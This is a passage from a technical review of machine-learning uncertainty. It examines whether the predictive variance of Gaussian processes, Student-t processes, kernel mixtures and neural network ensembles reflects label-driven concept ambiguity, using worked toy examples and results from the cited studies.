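The capacity reading can't hold for every ensemble, though. Fully trained networks in the infinite-width limit have no capacity left to add, but their variance at the small red round object is still 1.75. That variance comes from the random initial functions, which Dern's networks don't have. Whether ensemble variance reflects capacity or novelty therefore depends on where the randomness comes from.

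### Two sources of disagreement

Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separate the two sources. A network of finite width h starts from a random function, and its NTK is also random, because it depends on the initial parameters. They assume that training is linearised, meaning that the parameters follow the network's first-order approximation around its starting point. The variance of the trained predictions is then approximately a sum of several terms:

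- The random initial functions contribute a term of the same form as the infinite-width variance. It contains no labels, and it approaches the infinite-width variance as h grows.
- The randomness of the NTK contributes a term that contains the labels.
- The interaction of the two sources contributes further terms, which contain the initial function in place of the labels.

The terms that involve a random NTK all shrink in proportion to 1/h, and what remains shrinks as 1/h^2. The label-dependent term is the variance, over random initialisations, of:

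```
[ Θ_0(x, X) - a^T Θ_0(X, X) ] c,     where c = Θ^-1 y
```

Θ_0 is the finite network's own NTK, and a and Θ are computed from its average. The bracket is a random vector whose covariance depends on x, and the labels enter through the weights c. Doubling all the labels therefore quadruples the term, as it does with Dern's networks. Since each input has its own covariance matrix, changing the labels can also change which inputs have the largest variance. Doubling the network's width halves the correction, so the label-free term dominates in wide networks, at least when the labels are of ordinary size.

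In a toy problem with labels of 1 and −1, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the label-free part grew with distance from the data, while the label-dependent part followed the angle between the new input and the training inputs. They confirmed the predicted dependence on width with ensembles of 100 linearised networks trained on subsets of two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The proof covers one hidden layer, but deeper networks scaled the same way.

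Ordinary training isn't linearised, which could alter the corrections. Kobayashi and colleagues show that, for networks with one hidden layer, this changes the variance by at most the same order as the terms they describe, if the NTK changes in proportion to 1/h during training. Experiments support that rate, but existing proofs guarantee only the slower 1/√h. Kobayashi and colleagues add that nonlinear training could erase any finer detail. In their theory, labels therefore have a small role in wide networks, but we can conclude little from it about narrower networks whose kernels change substantially during training.

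The same decomposition suggests that we can remove either the random initial function or the randomness of the kernel, leaving an ensemble whose variance is mostly one term. Kobayashi and colleagues found that eliminating some of the noise changed the ensembles' uncertainty considerably and could improve their detection of unfamiliar inputs. By the formula, an ensemble without random initial functions would have zero variance everywhere if all the labels were zero, so removing those functions makes the variance depend more on the labels but not more on ambiguity.

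### What counts as novel to a wide network

Even as a measure of novelty, a network's variance is only as good as the kernel its architecture implies. The network at the start of this section has no bias terms, so halving every number in its input halves its output. The initial function and the weights a both halve, so the ensemble variance falls to a quarter.

Suppose the input is a photograph whose pixel values start at 0 for black. Halving its brightness then quarters the variance, whatever the picture shows. A learner trained on sunny photographs of tanks might therefore be less uncertain about a tank under cloud merely because the picture is dimmer. Bias terms break this exact relation, and people usually rescale images before training, but the example shows that the kernel of a sensible-looking network can still treat the wrong inputs as novel. Kobayashi and colleagues likewise note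 that even exact Bayesian methods are not guaranteed to detect out-of-distribution inputs without a proper definition of "out-of-distribution".

### Losses other than squared error

The separation between labels and variance depends on squared error as well as on infinite width. With squared error, the rate at which the output changes is linear in the current output, so the effects of the labels and of the initial function simply add. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead, which compares the label with a predicted probability. For two classes labelled 1 and 0, training in the same limit follows:

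```
df_t(x)/dt = - sum_i Θ(x, x_i) ( p(f_t(x_i)) - y_i ),     p(f) = 1 / (1 + e^-f)
```

The kernel is still fixed, but the probability p is a nonlinear function of the output, so how strongly training corrects the initial function now depends on the output's value, which in turn depends on the labels.

Suppose ten training photographs are identical, the kernel value between them is 1, and training penalizes moving the parameters away from their initial values. (Without the penalty, the output would grow forever if all the labels were 1.) If two networks start with slightly different outputs close to zero for this photograph, what fraction of the difference remains after training?

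| Labels of the ten photographs | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five 1s and five 0s | 9% | 29% |
| Ten 1s | 9% | 42% |

With squared error, 1/11 of the initial difference remains for any labels. With cross-entropy, the unanimous labels push the output to about 1.6, where the probability curve is flatter, so training reduces differences between networks less. The networks' outputs therefore differ more when the labels are unanimous than when they are split. Their predicted probabilities differ less, because a given difference in output changes the probability less where the curve is flatter. The remaining difference in probability is 0.071 times the initial difference in output for the split labels and 0.058 times for the unanimous ones.

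So infinitely wide classifiers can have label-dependent uncertainty even when they learn no features. But in this example, the labels affect the variance through the slope of the probability curve, and the ten photographs are the same picture, so there is no second concept that could make the networks' predictions differ.

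## Which Gaussian process models do respond to labels?

The posterior variance v(x) does not depend on the labels because we fix the kernel and the noise variance in advance and assume Gaussian noise. People often relax these assumptions in practice, and the labels then affect the error bars. In some models, the labels only widen or narrow every error bar by the same factor. For a learner to use the first answer to choose a better second question, the labels must also change which inputs rank as most uncertain.

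### Fitted hyperparameters

As mentioned earlier, people usually choose a model's hyperparameters, such as the length-scale and the noise variance, by maximizing the marginal likelihood. Its logarithm is:

```
log p(y) = - (1/2) y^T (K + s^2 I)^-1 y  -  (1/2) log det(K + s^2 I)  -  (n/2) log(2π)
```

The term with the labels penalises kernels under which the observed labels are surprising. The determinant penalises flexible kernels, which spread the prior over many possible sets of labels.

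The posterior variance depends on the labels when we fit the length-scale to them. Consider the two-point example, with noise-free labels at the inputs 0 and 1, and fit only the length-scale. The labels (1, 1) push it to infinity, because two equal labels become more probable as the function gets flatter, and the variance falls to 0 everywhere. The labels (1, −1) push the length-scale to 0, and the variance is then 1 everywhere except at the two training inputs.

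The length-scale can also change how inputs rank by variance. At a length-scale of 1, the variance is 0.050 at 1.3 and 0.030 at 0.5. At a length-scale of 0.3, the order reverses, with a variance of 0.63 at 1.3 and 0.88 at 0.5, because 0.5 is far from both training inputs relative to the length-scale, while 1.3 is fairly close to one of them.

Fitting has a larger effect when each feature has its own hyperparameter, a method called automatic relevance determination. In the three-feature example, where a teacher sorts objects by colour, shape or size, the three weights of the linear model then have separate prior variances λ1, λ2 and λ3, which we fit to the labels. Without noise, the labels of the two training objects determine w1 and the sum w2 + w3. Under the prior, w1 has variance λ1 and the sum has variance λ2 + λ3. A value z drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero is most probable when the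 variance is z^2, so the best fit has λ1 = w1^2 and λ2 + λ3 = (w2 + w3)^2.

If the small red square is labelled 1, then w1 = 1 and w2 + w3 = 0. The best fit is λ1 = 1 and λ2 = λ3 = 0, which switches off shape and size. The model then predicts 1 for the small red round object with a variance of 0, as it should.

If the small red square is labelled −1, then w1 = 0 and w2 + w3 = 1. The best fit has λ1 = 0 and λ2 + λ3 = 1, but the marginal likelihood is the same however the total is split between shape and size:

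| λ2 (shape) | λ3 (size) | Prediction for the small red round object | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here the variance is 4 λ2 λ3. An optimiser that starts with equal values keeps them equal and ends with a variance of 1, which happens to equal the variance over the two concepts. If the optimiser instead starts by favouring shape, it can end near the top row, where the variance is low even though the data do not support the prediction. Nothing in the fitted model would show that the bottom row fits equally well.

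The same thing happens with ordinary length-scales and noise. In *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes*, Riis, Antunes and colleagues (2022) plot two reasonable fits to one small dataset, one with a long length-scale and high noise and the other with a short length-scale and low noise. The posterior distribution over the two hyperparameters has a peak for each fit. People often start the hyperparameter search where the noise is low, or choose priors that favour low noise, but Riis and colleagues point out that this doesn't address which peak is right.

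### Student-t processes

Instead of picking one value for a hyperparameter, we can average over all its values, weighted by how well each explains the labels. For the overall scale of the kernel, this average has an exact formula, and the result is a Student-t process. If we use the same kernel, the mean is the same as for a Gaussian process, but the variance becomes:

```
v(x) × ( ν + y^T K^-1 y - 2 ) / ( ν + n - 2 )
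```

The parameter ν, which must exceed 2, controls how likely extreme values are. As ν grows, the factor approaches 1 and the model becomes a Gaussian process. The number y^T K^-1 y measures how surprising the labels are, and its average is n when the labels come from the Gaussian process. *Upgrading from Gaussian Processes to Student's-T Processes* (Tracey and Wolpert, 2018) uses this to explain the factor, which widens the error bars when the labels vary more than expected and narrows them when the labels vary less.

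In the two-point example with ν = 5, this gives:

| Labels at 0 and 1 | Factor | Variance at 0.5 | Variance at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.85 | 0.026 | 0.83 |
| 1 and −1 | 1.62 | 0.049 | 1.57 |
| 100 and −100 | 10,167 | 310 | 9,899 |

The third pair of labels now produces very large error bars, whereas a Gaussian process with a fixed scale would give the same variance for all three pairs. But the variance at 3 is still 32 times the variance at 0.5 for every pair, so the ranking of the inputs by variance hasn't changed.

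When the function's norm has a fixed bound, surprising labels narrow the interval, because fitting them uses up more of the allowed norm. In a Student-t process the scale is unknown, so large labels are evidence that the function varies a lot everywhere, and the interval widens.

Shah and colleagues derived the Student-t process from an inverse Wishart process prior, which draws an entire random covariance function around a base kernel. They proved that the resulting process is identical to one with a fixed kernel and a single unknown scale, so we can't learn from the labels which inputs are alike, even though the prior looks much richer. Roughly, a random covariance matrix from this prior rotates the function values in a uniformly random direction and stretches them. The rotation has no effect on average because the Gaussian values it acts on have the same distribution in every direction,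 which leaves only a random overall stretch.

The distribution of the sum of two independent Student-t variables has no simple formula, so Shah and colleagues include the noise in the kernel. The unknown scale then multiplies both the function and the noise, so surprising labels raise the estimated variance of both.

The factor doesn't detect concept ambiguity. In the three-feature example with unit weights and ν = 5, it is 0.8 if the small red square is labelled 1 and 0.7 if it is labelled −1. The variance at the small red round object is therefore 1.6 in the first case, where only colour fits the labels, and 1.4 in the second, where shape and size both fit. The ambiguous labels give the lower variance because a function that averages shape and size can fit them with smaller weights.

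Shah and colleagues compared the Student-t process with the Gaussian process on five regression problems, sampling the hyperparameters of both. The Student-t process assigned a higher likelihood to the test data on all five and had a lower squared error on three. For one problem, they drew the data from a Gaussian process with Gaussian noise. The Student-t process still had the better log-likelihood (−1.00 against −1.66), even though the Gaussian process was the right model. The label-dependent factor can hardly explain this, since it should be close to 1 with 80 training points drawn from a Gaussian process.

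Their other test was Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the minimum of a function that can be evaluated only a limited number of times, using a model to choose each input. They picked the input with the greatest expected improvement over the best value found so far. This criterion combines the predicted value with its uncertainty, so multiplying all the variances by the same number can change the choice without changing the ranking by variance. On a one-dimensional function with two local minima, the Student-t process came within 0.1% of the minimum after 8.1 evaluations on average, against 10.7 for the Gaussian process. On a six-dimensional function, the Student-t process explored each promising region more thoroughly before leaving it, so its progress came in steps.

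The Student-t process also did better in later tests. Tracey and Wolpert compared a Gaussian process with Student-t processes with ν = 5 and ν = 11 on two standard two-dimensional functions. Each of the 100 runs began with 20 evaluations and was allowed 100 more. Nearly all the Student-t runs found the minimum, while many of the Gaussian process runs didn't. The advantage was smaller on a third problem, designing an aircraft wing with seven parameters.

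van der Herten, Couckuyt and Dhaene (2016), in *Hypervolume-based Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization with Student-t Processes*, optimised three objectives at once on a test problem known to be hard for Gaussian processes. The Student-t process reached a good set of trade-offs with about 30% of the evaluations that the Gaussian process needed. When van der Herten and colleagues looked into why, they found that the Gaussian process had fitted large and unstable noise levels to some of the objectives, and the Student-t process had not. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better-fitted hyperparameters and not from the factor itself. None of these experiments tested whether the variance reveals that several explanations fit.

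### Averaging over several kernels

The scale is the least informative hyperparameter for our purpose because it doesn't determine which inputs are similar. If we average over different kernels, the labels can affect the posterior variance much more.

Suppose we have several candidate kernels. Let p_m be the probability of kernel m given the data, which is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. Write μ_m(x) and v_m(x) for the posterior mean and variance under kernel m. The mean of the mixture is the average of the means, and its variance follows from the definition of variance:

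```
μ(x)       =  sum_m p_m μ_m(x)
E[f(x)^2]  =  sum_m p_m ( v_m(x) + μ_m(x)^2 )

variance   =  E[f(x)^2] - μ(x)^2
           =  sum_m p_m v_m(x)   +   sum_m p_m ( μ_m(x) - μ(x) )^2
```

The total variance is the average of the variances v_m(x) plus the variance of the means μ_m(x). The variances v_m(x) do not depend on the labels, so the labels affect their average only through the probabilities p_m. The means depend directly on the labels. If each kernel represents one concept, the variance of the means measures how much predictions at x differ among the concepts that fit the labels.

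In the three-feature example, give each feature its own kernel, the product of the two objects' values on that feature. Under the colour kernel, every function is a multiple of the colour feature, and likewise for shape and size. With equal prior probabilities and almost no noise, the mixture gives these results for the small red round object:

| Label of the small red square | Kernels that fit | Their predictions | Average of the variances | Variance of the means | Total variance |
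|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | colour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | shape, size | 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total variance equals the variance over the three concepts, which no single Gaussian process could match for both labels. The result doesn't require noise-free labels. With a noise variance of 0.1, the total variance is 0.05 in the first row and 0.95 in the second.

The linear model with unit weights added the same three kernels together, which describes a function that is the sum of a colour part, a shape part and a size part. A mixture describes a function that depends on only one of colour, shape or size, but we don't know which. The curves in the mixture's posterior can therefore form separate clusters, here at 1 and −1, which is impossible for a single Gaussian process.

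The labels now affect the ranking too. In the earlier sticker example, the learner asked about a sticker, which neither training object had, instead of about shape and size. With one kernel per feature, the sticker kernel predicts 0 for both training objects, which doesn't fit their labels, so its probability drops to almost 0. A large red round object with a sticker then has a variance of 0. If the small red square is labelled −1, the learner asks about an object for which shape and size predict different labels.

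However, a mixture can only detect ambiguity between the kernels it includes. Suppose the teacher labels an object 1 when at least two of its three features are 1. This concept fits the labels when the small red square is labelled −1, and it labels the small red round object 1. Given that label, the mixture would select shape as the teacher's concept. It would then predict −1 with a variance of 0 for a large red square, but the teacher would label it 1.

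The mixture also needs a sensible way to compute each kernel's probability. *Enhancing Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning Through Kernel Diversity* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) fits each kernel's hyperparameters first, then weights the kernels by the marginal likelihood at the fitted values. This saves a great deal of computation but favours kernels with many hyperparameters, because the marginal likelihood is taken at each kernel's best values instead of being averaged over possible values.

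### Active learning with mixtures

In the three-feature example, the candidate kernels correspond exactly to the concepts. More often, people average over the length-scale and noise of one kernel, and the hypotheses differ in how quickly the function varies and how noisy the labels are. Riis and colleagues tested whether disagreement among such hypotheses is a good guide to where to measure next.

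They used a squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale for each input and drew sets of hyperparameters from their posterior distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method. They compared four rules for choosing the next input with the usual one, which picks the input with the largest variance:

- the average of the variances;
- the variance of the means, which they call Bayesian Query-by-Committee;
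- the sum of these two, which is the total variance of the mixture;
- the mutual information between the new label and the hyperparameters.

The test functions were six standard simulators with between one and six inputs. Each run started from three data points and added one at a time, and they repeated every run ten times from different starting points. They measured performance by the area under the learning curve, which adds up the error over the whole run, and reported how much each rule reduced this area compared with the usual one:

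| Rule for the next input | Reduction in prediction error | Reduction in negative log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the variances | 5% | 16% |
| Variance of the means | 9% | 41% |
| Total variance | 12% | 29% |
| Mutual information with the hyperparameters | −49% | −8% |

The variance of the means led to the best marginal likelihood overall, and the total variance led to the smallest prediction errors. The variance of the means reduced the error by 36% on one simulator but increased it by 9% on another. Across the six simulators, it reduced the error by 9% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The total variance reduced the error more consistently, by 12% on average with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.

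The rules based on disagreement did especially well on a simulator with a periodic signal that is easy to mistake for noise. The two peaks in the posterior then correspond to two explanations, signal or noise, and the variance of the means is large at the inputs where a measurement would distinguish them.

Mutual information did worst overall, although it is the score closest to the definition of concept ambiguity if each hyperparameter setting counts as a concept. Riis and colleagues suggest that it may be unsuitable for Gaussian process regression. But a rule designed only to identify the hyperparameters won't necessarily reduce errors across the whole input space, which is what the benchmark measured.

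When the model is wrong, choosing inputs by disagreement alone can work poorly, and also favouring novelty can help. In an extra test, the noise varied between inputs, but the model assumed it was the same everywhere. Choosing inputs by the variance of the means performed poorly, repeatedly selecting inputs in the middle, where the two explanations disagreed. Adding the average of the variances corrected this by drawing the search towards unexplored inputs.

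Hvarfner, Hutter and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Correcting Bayesian Optimization through Bayesian Active Learning*, argue that comparing only the means is too narrow. Two sets of hyperparameters can predict the same mean with very different error bars, for instance when they differ in the scale of the function. They therefore use a statistical distance to measure how far each model's whole predictive distribution is from the mixture's. Using the difference between the means as the distance recovers the variance of the means, and using the Kullback–Leibler divergence recovers mutual information. They report that their version outperformed earlier methods on several test functions.

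Uncertainty about hyperparameters covers more than concept ambiguity. In one illustration, three models disagree mainly about how noisy the data are, and the rule chooses to measure again at an input that already has a label. The second measurement helps in learning the noise level, but a teacher asked about the same object twice isn't told why, and neither answer identifies which concept was meant.

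Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to different families of kernels. When they compared three kernels on three optimisation problems, a different kernel was best on each. They report that their method gives better-calibrated predictions in active learning than methods that sample hyperparameters, and is up to 27 times as fast.

### Classification

When labels are classes, they affect the variance even with a fixed kernel. A Gaussian process classifier passes the function's value through a link, a curve that turns any number into a probability. With the logistic link, the probability of the label 1 is p = 1 / (1 + e^-f). The exact posterior is no longer Gaussian, so people usually approximate it. Laplace's method finds the most probable function values at the training inputs and fits a Gaussian there, using the curvature of the log-posterior. The variance is then:

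```
v(x) = k(x, x) - k_x^T (K + W^-1)^-1 k_x

where W is diagonal, with entries p_i (1 - p_i)
```

This is the regression formula with the noise variance s^2 replaced by 1 / (p_i (1 − p_i)), where p_i is the fitted probability at training input i. Labels that push the fitted probability towards 0 or 1 act like noisier measurements, because the logistic curve is flatter there.

The effect is small in the three-feature example with unit weights. The variance at the small red round object is 2.69 if the small red square is labelled 1 and 2.72 if it is labelled −1. It is slightly higher in the ambiguous case because the two training objects have a negative covariance under the prior, which makes opposite labels easier to fit with large function values than equal labels. The difference does not come from the number of concepts that fit.

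The variance of the function is not the only measure available, however. The mutual-information score of Houlsby and colleagues also depends on the mean. It subtracts the entropy that would remain if we knew the function, which matters in classification. A learner that simply asks about the most unpredictable labels can get stuck on inputs near the boundary between classes, or where the labels are inherently random. Houlsby and colleagues derived an accurate approximation for the probit link, in which the probability of the label 1 is Φ(f), the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian:

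```
score = h( Φ( m / sqrt(v + 1) ) )  -  C exp( -m^2 / (2 (v + C^2)) ) / sqrt(v + C^2)

where h(p) = -p log2 p - (1 - p) log2 (1 - p)   and   C = sqrt(π ln 2 / 2) = 1.04
```

Putting in the regression means and variance from the three-feature example gives:

| Label of the small red square | Mean | Variance | Probability of the label 1 | Score | Concept ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.35 bits | 0 bits |
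| −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 bits | 1 bit |

The score is higher in the ambiguous case, but by only 0.06 bits. Treating the labels as classes rather than numbers, with Laplace's method and the probit link, gives 0.42 and 0.46 bits, an even smaller gap.

The score is well below 1 bit in the ambiguous case because many of the functions have values near 0 at this object. The probit link turns such values into probabilities near one half, so knowing the function would still leave the label unpredictable. Multiplying all the function values by 10 removes this effect by making the link almost a sharp threshold, and the scores rise to 0.74 and 0.93 bits.

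The score stays high in the unambiguous case because the functions that fit still include every combination "colour + c × (shape − size)". With a sharp threshold, about 24% of them label the small red round object −1, so the score stays at about 0.8 bits even as the threshold gets sharper.

The labels can change how this score ranks inputs. In the two-point example, the inputs −2 and 3 have the same variance by symmetry. If we pass the regression predictions through the probit link, the labels 3 and 0 give a score of 0.25 bits at −2 and 0.27 bits at 3, and swapping the labels swaps the scores. The score sensibly ranks inputs lower where the model predicts confidently, but it doesn't detect whether several concepts fit.

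Houlsby and colleagues also suggest a version closer to what we need, in which we choose which unknowns to learn about and average over the rest. They note that with automatic relevance determination, it may make sense to treat the hyperparameters as the quantities of interest and the function itself as a nuisance. The score then measures how much we would learn from a label about which features matter.

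We can try this by combining a classifier with the mixture of one kernel per feature. Under each kernel, f is a single weight times the feature, and the weight has a standard Gaussian prior. The probability Φ(w) is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the calculation reduces to simple counting. After two labels that a feature explains, for example, the probability that it explains the next one is 3/4. The mutual information between the choice of kernel and the label of the small red round object is:

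| Label of the small red square | After both labels once | After each label three times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 bits | 0.05 bits |
| −1 | 0.15 bits | 0.45 bits |

The score is three times as high in the ambiguous case after two labels, and the ratio grows to more than nine as labels accumulate. Both values start low because the probit link allows for mistaken labels. If the small red square is labelled 1, colour is the only feature that explains both labels, but the probability of colour is only 50% when each label is given once and 91% when each is given three times. The classifier treats each repetition as new evidence, as it would an independent measurement, but a teacher who answers consistently adds no information by repeating a label.

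## What changes when a network learns its features?

In the kernel regime, a network's kernel doesn't change during training, so the variance across infinitely wide networks doesn't depend on the labels. Outside this regime, training changes the hidden layers, and therefore which inputs have similar representations. The labels can then change the variance at one input without changing it at another. This could in principle make the variance respond to concept ambiguity, but it can also remove signs of that ambiguity.

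### A network that drops a feature

In the three-feature example, a teacher has labelled a large red round object 1 and now labels a small red square. Suppose that after training, the network's hidden layer has nonzero weights on only one of colour, shape and size. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes a similar process, called input feature selection, in two-layer networks. The weights on relevant input dimensions grow, and some neurons specialise in them while others stay inactive.

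If the network's hidden layer responds only to shape, the large red round object and the small red round object produce identical activations there, because they differ only in size. Any variance we compute from these activations is therefore the same for both objects. The large one is a training input, so if the observations have no noise, the variance is 0 for both.

| Label of the small red square | Feature the network reads | Prediction for the small red round object | Variance on the learned features | Concept ambiguity |
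|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | colour | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| −1 | shape | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| −1 | size | −1 | 0 | 1 bit |

The first row improves on the linear kernel with unit weights, which gives a variance of 2 at an object whose label the teacher has already settled. In the other two rows, the network has learned one of two equally good concepts, and its features no longer contain evidence of the other. Fitted hyperparameters that switch off a feature also remove this evidence. We could still detect the ambiguity by comparing a network that uses shape with one that uses size, if training produces both kinds.

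### Labels that only rescale the variance

Real networks rarely drop a feature so cleanly, so we need a theory of how labels change the kernel. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved one case exactly. Their networks have several layers of weights but no nonlinearity, so each computes a linear function of its input. The weights have a Gaussian prior, and predictions are averages over the posterior, as in Bayesian regression.

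With one hidden layer of width h, the output is:

```
f(x) = (1/√h) × sum_j a_j (w_j · x)
```

If the output weights a_j are fixed, the function is a Gaussian process with kernel c × (x · x'), where c is the average of the squared output weights. So the network is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel whose scale c is unknown. Adding more linear layers changes the distribution of c, but c is still a single number.

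The effect is the same as in a Student-t process. Without noise, the mean is the ordinary Gaussian process mean, and the labels multiply v(x) by one factor everywhere. Li and Sompolinsky calculated this factor for L hidden layers in the limit where the width and the number of training inputs n grow together. With a prior variance of 1 for the weights, their result is:

```
predictive variance = u^L × v(x),     where  1 - u = ( n - y^T K^-1 y / u^L ) / h
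```

The factor is 1 when the network is infinitely wide, or when y^T K^-1 y equals n. Otherwise it increases with y^T K^-1 y, like the Student-t factor.

For the three-feature example we can also average over c exactly at small widths. A network with one hidden layer of width 4 gives these variances at the small red round object:

| Label of the small red square | y^T K^-1 y | Factor | Variance | Concept ambiguity |
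|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 0 bits |
| −1 | 1/2 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 1 bit |

The ambiguous labels give the lower variance, as they did with the Student-t process. If both objects had the label 10, the factor would be 5.4.

Networks with several outputs have a matrix in place of u^L. The labels can then make one output more uncertain than another, but the matrix is the same at every input, so the inputs still have the same uncertainty ranking as under v(x). The result is less simple with label noise, because the factor multiplies the kernel but not the noise. The labels then also affect how heavily the model smooths the data, as they do when we fit the signal variance to the labels.

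The labels change the hidden layers of these networks. Li and Sompolinsky found that the average similarity between two training inputs in a hidden layer gains a term proportional to the product of their labels, so inputs with equal labels become more alike. This term is of order 1/h and grows with depth relative to the rest of the kernel. The noise-free predictive variance, however, only changes scale.

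This result is exact only for linear networks. Li and Sompolinsky also proposed an approximate version for ReLU networks, which agreed with their simulations at modest depth. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested the idea in nonlinear networks with up to ten hidden layers. A uniformly rescaled kernel accounted for most of the gap between finite Bayesian networks and the infinite-width Gaussian process, especially at moderate depth and with moderate amounts of data. The paper recommends this rescaling as the baseline for claims of richer feature learning. If the paper is right, much of the labels' effect in such networks barely changes how inputs rank by uncertainty.

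### Kernels that turn towards the labels

Other theories let the labels change the kernel's shape as well as its scale. *Lecture notes* (2026) derive both the rescaling and the adaptation theories, and recover the NNGP kernel by leaving out the terms that contain the data. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) proves that whenever the labels are not all zero, the most probable kernel under the posterior differs from the NNGP kernel. The most probable kernel balances likelihood under the prior against how well kernel regression fits the labels.

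*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) gives the clearest formulas. It covers infinitely wide networks whose output is divided by the width h, rather than by √h as in the earlier kernel-regime network. Because the output scale is smaller, the hidden units must change noticeably to fit the labels, so the network learns features even at infinite width. A number γ sets the strength of feature learning, and γ near 0 recovers the fixed kernel.

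Suppose the training inputs are uncorrelated, so K is the identity matrix, the label vector y has length 1, and there is no noise. For a linear network with one hidden layer, the learned kernel on the training inputs is then:

```
K_learned = I + (c - 1) y y^T,     where  c = 1 + γ^2 / c
```

When γ = 1, c is 1.62, and the kernel value between two training inputs falls from 0 to −0.31 if their labels are opposite, or rises to 0.31 if their labels are equal. So in the first case, the network has learned to treat the two inputs as opposites because their labels are opposite.

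It would be natural to expect that a kernel so strongly shaped by labels also has a label-dependent posterior variance. For linear layers without noise, it doesn't. Before training, a hidden unit's activation at a new input x splits into a part a^T z, predicted from its activations z at the training inputs, and an independent remainder with variance v(x). The labels change the distribution of z but provide no information about the remainder. Writing k' and K' for the learned kernel, we get:

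```
k'(x, x) = a^T K' a + v(x)          k'_x = K' a

k'(x, x) - k'_x^T K'^-1 k'_x = v(x)
```

The variance under the learned kernel at the small red round object is therefore 2, whichever label the small red square gets. The same steps apply to each additional linear layer. This kind of feature learning stretches directions that the training data already determine, but the noise-free variance comes only from directions the training data leave undetermined.

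This result can fail for two reasons. First, a ReLU unit responds nonlinearly, so its output at x is no longer the sum of a part predicted linearly from the training inputs and an independent remainder. Second, in Lauditi and colleagues' experiments on photographs, the hidden activations became non-Gaussian and the images clustered by category. The variance computed from such features can depend on the labels differently at each input.

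Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights during training, can also break it. Lauditi and colleagues show that the random initial activations fade exponentially under weight decay, leaving only what the labels sustain. In the three-feature example, a linear network with slight weight decay ends with hidden units that all respond to the same combination of features. If the small red square has the label 1, this combination is colour. If it has the label −1, the combination is the average of shape and size. In that second case, the small red round object gets the prediction 0 with no variance on the hidden features, although the two concepts give it opposite labels.

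In a test with a two-layer network of 5,000 hidden units, Lauditi and colleagues' adaptive kernels told photographs of airplanes from photographs of cars with lower test error than fixed kernels, except over a narrow range of small training sets, where learning features led to overfitting. But these kernels give a deterministic prediction, so the predictive variance in this limit is zero at every input for any labels, whereas the NNGP has a variance from averaging over random weights. To get error bars, we would have to insert the learned kernel into the formula for v(x), with the results described above.

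### Disagreement that shrinks with width

The variance is zero in this limit because dividing the output by the width makes the random initial function vanish as the network grows. In the kernel regime, that function caused the variance of 1.75 across networks at the small red round object. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated that when networks learn features, the variance of a prediction across random initialisations shrinks in proportion to 1/h, where h is the width.

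The labels enter what remains. In the simplest case, a two-layer network with frozen features learns one training input with label y, and its initial output has been subtracted. If λ is the infinite-width kernel's value at that input, the variance of the prediction there after training time t is:

```
κ y^2 t^2 e^(-2λt) / h
```

where κ measures how much the kernel varies between random initialisations. The variance rises early in training and returns to zero as the network fits the label. At a new input it stays positive. Networks that learn features more strongly end with a lower variance there, because the kernel and the training errors evolve together and the kernel's fluctuations partly cancel. These formulas don't count how many concepts fit the labels.

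The shrinkage also depends on the amount of data. In a two-layer linear network with n training inputs, the variance of the training predictions grows roughly as n/h, even if the overall size of the label vector stays fixed. The approximation fails when n is comparable to h, as it usually is in practice, so the limit may be a poor guide to networks trained on millions of examples.

Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore also trained ensembles of eight six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. At the same training time, the wider networks' predictions differed more from one another, because wider networks learn faster and were further along. At equal ensemble training accuracy, their predictions consistently differed less. Stronger feature learning also reduced these differences, with little effect on accuracy.

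Small disagreement can still be informative if its pattern across inputs stays the same, since we could multiply it by h. *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) suggests computing this limiting variance directly from an equation and using it as an uncertainty estimate, which would avoid training many networks. Fixed thresholds are harder to handle, since a threshold chosen for a narrow network would flag fewer inputs in a wide one.

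### Wide networks as hidden ensembles

Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports this kind of shrinkage in ordinary classifiers and calls it epistemic uncertainty collapse. The argument starts from ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose each network learns shape or size by a coin flip and predicts 1 or −1 for the small red round object. The variance between networks is 1. If we average the predictions within groups of M networks, the variance between the group averages is only 1/M. With 100 networks per group it is 0.01, though the individual networks disagree as much as before.

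Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network resembles such a group because its layers average over many units. In the example, half the hidden units might respond to shape and half to size. The network would then predict 0 for the small red round object, and so would every other network trained the same way, so their agreement would hide the ambiguity within each one.

To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers on MNIST's handwritten digits and varied the width of the networks. Each image's score was the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of network. The test images came from MNIST, Dirty-MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Dirty-MNIST includes digits that people could read in more than one way, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, which are novel to the networks. The last column gives the probability that a picture of clothing scores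 higher than a digit.

| Relative width | Mean score, MNIST | Mean score, Dirty-MNIST | Mean score, Fashion-MNIST | Clothing scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.228 | 82.4% |
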